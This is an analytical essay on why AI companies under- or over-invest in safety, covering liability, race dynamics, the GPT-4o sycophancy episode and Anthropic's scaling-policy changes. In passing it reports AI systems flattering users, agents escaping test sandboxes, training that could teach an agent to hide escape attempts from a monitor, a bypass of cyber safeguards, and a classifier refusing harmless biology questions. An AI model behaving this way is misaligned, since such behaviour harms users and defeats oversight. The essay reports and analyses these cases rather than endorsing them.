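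In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

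The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and said that many weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

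The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

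Safeguards clearly played a part in the government's decision to lift the restrictions. In *Locked Down*, a commentary on the government's growing control of AI, Leicht writes that Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers over long negotiations before officials were satisfied. By the government's account, promises mattered too. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

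Politics may have mattered too. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). With so little formal review, it is hard to know what a better safeguard would have achieved in June.

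Anthropic has not published what the suspension cost. At its average third-quarter revenue of about $183 million a day, a model that brought in a tenth of sales would earn about $330 million in 18 days. The actual loss may have been smaller because customers could still use older Claude models. Investors also had to consider the risk of another suspension. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that the threat of an order can cost a company far more than a few weeks of sales.

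Anthropic admitted that the new safeguard would flag more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the returned model also refused basic biology questions. So the government rewarded a stricter classifier while customers objected to it.

Other developers now have a strong reason to satisfy officials before a launch. The government also previewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, and Leicht argues that no sensible developer will simply release a frontier model again. If approval depends on safeguards, a good classifier can be worth the entire profit from a launch. But approval rewards safeguards that officials can test and that address dangers they already worry about. The June order concerned hacking, so a developer that had spent the same effort on preventing its agents from deceiving their operators would have got little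 credit.

### Would companies do the work anyway?

If safety work makes money, companies have a reason to do it themselves. Some people who fund or carry out AI safety research see this as a problem for their own work. A company that follows the test above keeps buying safeguards until the next one would cost more than it brings in. If that point is $200 million a year and a charity pays for $50 million of the same work, the company can cut its own spending to $150 million, and the public is no safer. On this view, charities should pay for work that companies have little reason to do, such as ambitious research that may never help a product, or ways to verify an international treaty.

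A second version of the argument is that small incidents serve as warnings. The loss *L* in the company's test can change, because a visible incident makes customers, governments and the company itself take the danger more seriously. After the Hugging Face break-in, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and strengthened their test environments. A safeguard that had prevented the break-in would also have prevented that reaction. If each small incident leads to more caution, preventing small incidents may leave long-run safety about the same. It could even do harm if the first failure anyone notices comes from a model powerful enough to cause a disaster.

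The reaction to the Hugging Face incident supports part of this. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. But neither company fixed its test environments in time after the earlier incidents with o1 and Mythos Preview. An accident may be forgotten or may prompt a badly designed rule, so allowing one to happen is an unreliable way to increase caution, and it harms people who never agreed to take part.

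Another reason to do commercially useful work early is that a company that would eventually build the same safeguard might start only after an incident reveals the value of *L*. If capability doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold during a six-month delay. Outside researchers who publish a working method six months sooner save that time for every developer that adopts it, including developers that would never have paid for the research.

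The quality of safety work also matters, because a company can often reduce visible incidents with less effort than it takes to reduce the danger. Suppose a monitor catches an agent trying to leave its sandbox. The developer could find out why the agent tried, or it could train the agent until the monitor stops raising alarms. The second option is quicker but might produce an agent that hides its attempts better. Both would look the same in a report to investors, and customers might be equally happy with either, but someone who cares about severe harm has a reason to insist on the first.

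Developers can also produce warning signs before anyone is harmed. During its September pause, OpenAI had its models attack their own training environments and published much of what they found. Tests like these can alarm officials and competitors the way an accident would, provided the company reports the failures as well as the fixes.

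## Why might a profit-seeking company still do too little?

A company that weighs its own costs and benefits honestly can still turn down a safeguard that the public badly needs, because it counts only the losses it would bear itself. This omission matters more for larger disasters.

In an invented example, a frontier developer's model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of damage, about a sixth of what the world produces in a year. A safeguard that costs $5 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.1%. On average, the public would gain 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion a year, four times the safeguard's cost.

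The company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly the estimate for Anthropic in late October 2026. It can't lose more than its own value, so the safeguard saves it at most 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year. If it cares only about profit, it won't pay for the safeguard, and society gives up a net benefit of $15 billion a year. The company would need another $3.5 billion a year, such as from extra sales, to make the safeguard worth paying for.

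### Harm that falls on outsiders

A company may pay nothing for harm its models cause, even when it could easily afford to. Suppose criminals use an Anthropic model to plan a cyberattack that costs a group of hospitals $2 billion. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, so it could cover the whole bill. But if nobody can trace the attack to its model, or the law doesn't hold the developer responsible, the hospitals bear the cost. External harm like this weakens a company's incentive to prevent small accidents as well as large ones.

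Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the company's prospectus describes catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic, and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. His register of 103 AI risks includes the cases of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label disturbing material. Anthropic's models had no part in those two cases, and companies write prospectuses for investors, so the omissions are not a flaw in the document. But they show why investors' losses are a poor measure of the harm AI can do.

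### Harm too large to pay for

Even when a court holds a company fully responsible, the company may not have enough money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the chance of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident would cause losses of *ℓ*, the best choice for society minimises

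x + p(x) × ℓ.

A company whose assets, *y*, are smaller than the losses, and which is neutral about risk, minimises this instead:

x + p(x) × y.

A company that could cause more damage than it can pay for ignores any losses beyond those that would bankrupt it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely. A frontier developer could make the same two mistakes by training a model it shouldn't train and then safeguarding it poorly.

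The table applies the model to the safeguard in the worked example, for disasters of different sizes. It assumes that the company always pays as much as it can.

| Damage from the disaster | Public's yearly gain from the safeguard | Company's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
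| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1.5 billion |

Up to $1.5 trillion, the company's interest matches the public's. Above that, further damage costs the company nothing.

A company's incentive to be careful depends on the type of liability it faces. Under strict liability, it pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, and Shavell found that this gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. In the worked example, the safeguard is worth $1.5 billion to the company under strict liability, because it cuts the risk of ruin from 0.2% to 0.1%. Under negligence, a company with the safeguard would owe nothing, so the safeguard would remove the whole 0.2% risk and be worth $3 billion. That is still less than its $5 billion cost, but it would be enough if the safeguard cost $2.5 billion.

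This result depends on courts knowing what proper care was, when the technology's own developers disagree about what that is. It also depends on a blameless company keeping its value after a $20 trillion disaster, which seems unlikely.

Insurance premiums could make a company pay for a large risk in advance. But Anthropic has warned investors that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) says the prospectus also describes the market for AI insurance as young and warns that some cover may be unavailable on reasonable terms, or at all. These warnings are plausible, since insurers have little experience of AI losses and a single disaster could produce claims in many places at once.

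A company might not want full cover even if an insurer offered it. If the company in the example bought insurance against the whole $20 trillion loss, 92.5% of the premium would pay for the part above $1.5 trillion, which the company would never have to bear without insurance.

### Safety that buyers can't check

Customers can't reward a company for safety they can't observe. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes this problem in the used-car market. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls.

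AI developers can face a similar problem. Suppose customers would pay $130 a month for a service they knew to be safe and $100 for one they knew to be careless. The safe service costs $110 to provide and the careless one $90. If customers can't tell them apart and expect half of all services to be safe, they will pay $115. A careful developer then earns $5 per customer and a careless one earns $25, so developers cut their safeguards. Once customers realise this, they pay only $100, and a developer that stayed careful would lose $10 per customer. Every developer ends up careless and earns $10 per customer, although each could have earned $20 from a safe service if customers had known it was safe.

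This problem affects protection that customers want for themselves. Few would pay extra for protection against biological weapons, even if they could verify it.

Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's car market, who know which cars are bad, AI developers often don't know how safe their own models are. A developer can therefore mislead customers about safety without lying. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

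### Disasters that rarely happen

A company could accept responsibility for all the harm it causes, have the money to pay for it, and still spend too little on safeguards because its managers judge their work by recent results. The $5 billion safeguard would cost $1.25 billion every quarter. thezvi puts Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 at about $1.85 billion, an 11% margin. The safeguard would have taken about two-thirds of that profit.

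The safeguard raises a company's chance of avoiding the catastrophe over ten years from 98% to 99%, so its benefit would almost never appear in the accounts. An executive who cancels it saves the company $50 billion over the decade and will very probably appear to have made the right decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, but a company can also fail its own customers when the product qualities that keep them coming back are bad for them. The best-documented case is an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

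OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked helpful alone, but together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

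*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI chose a handful of candidate versions of the update that scored well on intelligence and safety, then tried them on a small share of users. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid it in its own guidelines and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

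Some staff who tried HH by hand thought something was wrong, but accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy.

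OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Complaints began at once. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

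The company called the release a mistake and changed its process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or sycophancy even when user trials looked good, to add sycophancy tests, and to give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand. It also said it would train more on long-term user satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but a user can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is harming them.

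Neither account describes anyone who expected HH to hurt people and released it for the money. Since early 2023, OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT, but two years later it still had no launch test for sycophancy, though one would have cost very little. Commercial priorities had shaped what the company measured, so the decision to release HH looked well supported.

The quick withdrawal is evidence that customers can correct a company when a fault annoys them. They did much less to correct the milder sycophancy in the late-March version that OpenAI restored. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

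### Does flattery keep users coming back?

Experiments suggest that a company might do too little about sycophancy because users respond well to it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. After eight rounds of conversation, those who used the sycophantic model thought themselves 25% more in the right than those who used the other model, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

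The study measured what people said they would do after one conversation, so it can't show how many would have apologised or returned. But it identifies a harm that customer ratings would miss. Part of that harm falls on people other than the user, such as the friend who never gets an apology and may not use ChatGPT. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that users' conversations with other people also become less rewarding over time.

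Flattery also has commercial limits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects reports from users, some of whom said that feedback became meaningless once ChatGPT would validate any position. Others said its validation had helped their mental health, so a developer that removes all warmth may also do some harm.

OpenAI had its own evidence that heavy use and wellbeing can conflict. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT made anyone worse off, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it means a company can't treat rising use as a sign that its users are doing well.

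Serious harm is also too rare to show up in a small trial. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. That would be about seven people in a trial of 10,000, but it came to 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising mental health problems. Some users found it cold, and after a backlash the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

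OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says the official reason was falling traffic. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, and that the company had credited the model with large gains in daily users. OpenAI did eventually choose the safer product, but this took almost ten months from the April 2025 rollback, and the old model's commercial value had probably fallen by then.

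Legal pressure has grown since then. In June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October eight states sued, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these claims. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no system is perfect and that it had added protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

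Florida's separate lawsuit alleges that OpenAI allowed one week for safety testing before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 so that it could launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* also quotes an email in the complaint from Jan Leike to OpenAI's board. Leike wrote that the company put product and revenue first, "with alignment and safety coming third". The email is stronger evidence than the state's own claims because an insider wrote it at the time, but it gives only one side of an internal dispute.

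### Would founders, reputation or goodwill close the gap?

Self-preservation adds little to the incentive to build safeguards in the worked example, even though the people who run an AI company would suffer in a catastrophe too. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, and that each values their own life at $15 million, a little above the figure US government departments use. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $15,000 to each of them, or about $80 million in total. That reduces the shortfall from $3.5 billion to about $3.4 billion. Each employee would have to value their own life at about $660 million to close it.

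Concern for other people could give the company a far stronger reason to buy the safeguard. Of the $20 trillion in damage, $18.5 trillion falls on people outside the company. If its leaders valued each dollar of that harm at just 19 cents, the safeguard would be worth $5 billion to them and they would buy it. Anthropic's founders could act this way because a company they own holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

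They would also have to believe that the safeguard works and that the danger is real. They do seem to fear the danger. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, yet Amodei still runs a company that builds it. A founder who thinks the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier may see spending $5 billion to stay there as a safety measure too.

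Concern for reputation does more to strengthen a company's incentive to prevent moderate harms than catastrophes. If customers lose trust, a break-in that does $2 billion of damage might cost a developer $50 billion in market value, giving it more reason to prevent the break-in than the victims' losses alone would. But the calculation for the $20 trillion catastrophe already includes the loss of everything the company has, including its reputation, so counting reputational damage separately would not increase the company's loss.

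A reputation for safety could still bring in customers before any disaster. If each extra dollar of sales left 45 cents after computing and infrastructure costs, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the company would need about $7.8 billion more in yearly sales to make up the $3.5 billion. That would be an increase of about 12% over its third-quarter rate, which is large but not impossible. It would have to win those sales with a safeguard that customers can't inspect and that mostly protects other people.

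One developer's accident may also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". The careless company would then bear only part of the lost trust, and a careful one could lose business because of another company's mistake.

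Anthropic and OpenAI already accepted costs for safety in the pauses of 2026. By the earlier estimates, a month's delay costs a company of Anthropic's size $1 billion to $2 billion in a quarter. If a company were willing to give up that much every year beyond what it expected to get back, the shortfall in the worked example would shrink to $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

That may be too generous, because the pauses also served the companies' own interests, for example by protecting valuable model weights from theft. A pause is also temporary, whereas the safeguard in the example costs $5 billion every year, even when nothing goes wrong. In thezvi, Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic's prospectus played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only if the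 rest of the industry does too.

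## What does competition do to a careful company?

A company that would slow down if its rivals did may still end up racing them. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a new model. Each can take time to finish its safeguards, or skip them and release early. The table gives invented earnings for each combination of choices, with A's first.

| | B takes time | B skips |
|---|---|---|
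| **A takes time** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A skips** | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping. If B takes time, A earns 14 by skipping and 10 by taking time. If B skips, A earns 8 by skipping and 4 by taking time. B is in the same position, so both skip and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had taken time. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The companies may do better if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each takes time until the other skips, and then skips in every later round. The first company to skip gains 4 in that round but loses 2 in every later one. Taking time is the better choice if each company values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. A company that expects the race to end soon, with one permanent winner, will value later rounds much less.

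### When cooperation holds

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. It helps if the companies trust each other, gain a lot when all of them are careful, and lose a lot when none of them is. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by exploiting a careful rival.

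Trust isn't enough in the example, because A earns 4 more by skipping even if it is certain that B will take time. Something has to reduce the 14 that A earns in that case, such as a penalty from customers or a regulator for releasing a model without safeguards. If the 14 falls to 9, A should take time once it is at least 80% sure that B will. If, in addition, a company that takes time alone earns 7 instead of 4, A needs to be only 50% sure.

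Fear of a shared disaster can have a similar effect. Suppose that releasing without safeguards has a chance *q* of destroying both companies, whether one of them skips or both do. If B takes time, skipping is worth 14 × (1 − q) to A, which is less than the 10 it gets from taking time once *q* is above about 29%. But if A expects B to skip, the danger exists whatever A does, and A still prefers the 8 × (1 − q) from skipping to the 4 × (1 − q) from taking time. Above that threshold, each company therefore does what it expects the other to do.

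*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts how two chief executives described their position in much this way at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### A race with one winner

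Companies can also cut safeguards a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed.

Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. The number *e* measures hostility, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

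The authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

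s = μ / (e × n),

with a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their hostility rises. It increases with *μ*, because cutting precautions then gives a team less of an advantage compared with differences in ability.

If every team knows everyone's ability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

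The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This race is usually more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. But when ability matters little and hostility is low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's ability than if each knows only its own. When ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that cuts its precautions is then less likely to win.

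In all three cases the most able team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety, but the cuts to safety make a disaster more likely.

The model covers a single race in which each team chooses its level of safety once, but frontier developers release several AI models a year and can respond to what their rivals do.

### Races in which companies can respond

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that each develop their technology until they decide to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The leading company's progress determines the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

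Suppose another month of development would raise all of a company's future profits by 3% but have a 4% chance of ending them. The company would prefer to stop, as long as its rival stopped too. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past this point in any equilibrium, because a company that stops knows its rival will stop too.

Competition can still lead companies to take the technology much further than they would without it. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two companies competing for market share can take it about 3.4 times as far as they would if the market were always split evenly.

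If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain in the model. They may also race for ever if each has too little trust in the other's willingness to stop. Information therefore helps in this model, because a company that sees its rival stop learns that it can safely stop too. It mostly does harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a company that sees its rival's ability learns how much risk it must take to win. Even in the first model, faster news can backfire, because each company may wait for the other to stop first.

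*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader pauses once it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies can settle into either pattern. Faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint more likely.

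AISI's leaders say companies keep their newest models internal for months. If so, restraint is harder to sustain, because one company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Both papers also assume a disaster that ends the companies' own profits. Fear of such a disaster would do little to prevent harm that falls mostly on outsiders.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that when the winner of a race gains a large advantage, the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The two-company example shows how this can happen. If A is sure that B will skip, the size of the disaster doesn't affect A's choice, because A can't prevent it. Fear of a disaster restrains a company only if holding back makes the disaster less likely, for example by leading its rival to hold back too.

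### Anthropic drops its duty to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, the company would pause training more powerful ones or delay their release.

The duty always had an exception for competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

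On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the duty to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards as part of its own plan, but protecting model weights from the strongest government attackers became an industry-wide recommendation.

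The policy introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, which Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments. They include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for security threats. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of the company's models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify them. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its rivals. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

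Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still requires a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
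- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut safeguards is greatest. The first rule's duty to delay can also expire too soon. If Anthropic leads by four months and a safeguard takes twelve months to build, the duty could end eight months before the safeguard is ready.

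The company has revised the policy four times since February. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and it allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must still see them, and the rest receive a version with as few redactions as possible.

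### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that its tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, which made it harder to persuade others of the danger. It added that governments had moved slowly and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company, citing a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called stopping the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic admitted in the new policy that it had not yet faced the situation of pausing while careless rivals moved ahead.

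Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and has a financial interest in Anthropic, argued that fixed promises can do harm because they may commit scarce staff to the wrong safeguards. A threshold that forces a pause also gives the company a strong reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. He said he had felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He expected staff to achieve more with goals they thought they could reach than with goals that looked impossible.

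Karnofsky also denied that the industry was in a prisoner's dilemma. He said that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In the two-company example, this means that B skips no matter what A does, so A can only choose between 8 and 4. He didn't name the companies, which makes the claim hard to check.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcomed the fact that the Risk Reports would cover internal models. But they thought that dropping the duty to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would now damage its reputation less.

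They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, for example, without waiting for its rivals. They argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should push harder for it.

### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some of its staff had described it as binding. In an earlier online exchange, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

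Hubinger replied that he had been describing the policy's lines and had not promised that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, accepted more of the criticism. He thought the new policy was better than the old one, but said the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those responsible.

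Breaking a promise can be the right decision and still damage trust. Habryka thought that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it to account. The promise had helped the company win the trust of people worried about AI, some of whom went to work there. Those people and the company's rivals now have less reason to rely on its next promise. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, low trust between companies is enough to keep them racing.

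thezvi also quotes a warning from Chris Painter of METR. Without fixed thresholds, he said, the danger might grow slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's later conduct doesn't settle the dispute. The training delay it disclosed to investors in October shows it can still hold back without the old duty, but the delay also protected its own intellectual property. A better test would be a long pause that mainly protected other people while a rival moved ahead.

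### How other companies' policies treat rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for careless competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

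Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole field uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| Policy | Starting point | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Strong safeguards at each threshold | A careless rival lets Anthropic lower them |
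| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company's own, less demanding plan | Anthropic must delay if it is well ahead or if all relevant rivals are careful |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards for High and Critical models | A careless rival lets OpenAI lower them, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended safeguards at each threshold | Adoption may depend on the rest of the field |

A conditional promise makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that is careful whatever happens gives its rival no reason to be careful too. But the result depends on where the companies start. If every developer copied Anthropic's 2024 rule, all of them would start with strong safeguards and keep them until one company dropped its own. Under the 2026 rule, each could wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards first, and possibly none would. The weakness of the older rule is that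 a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

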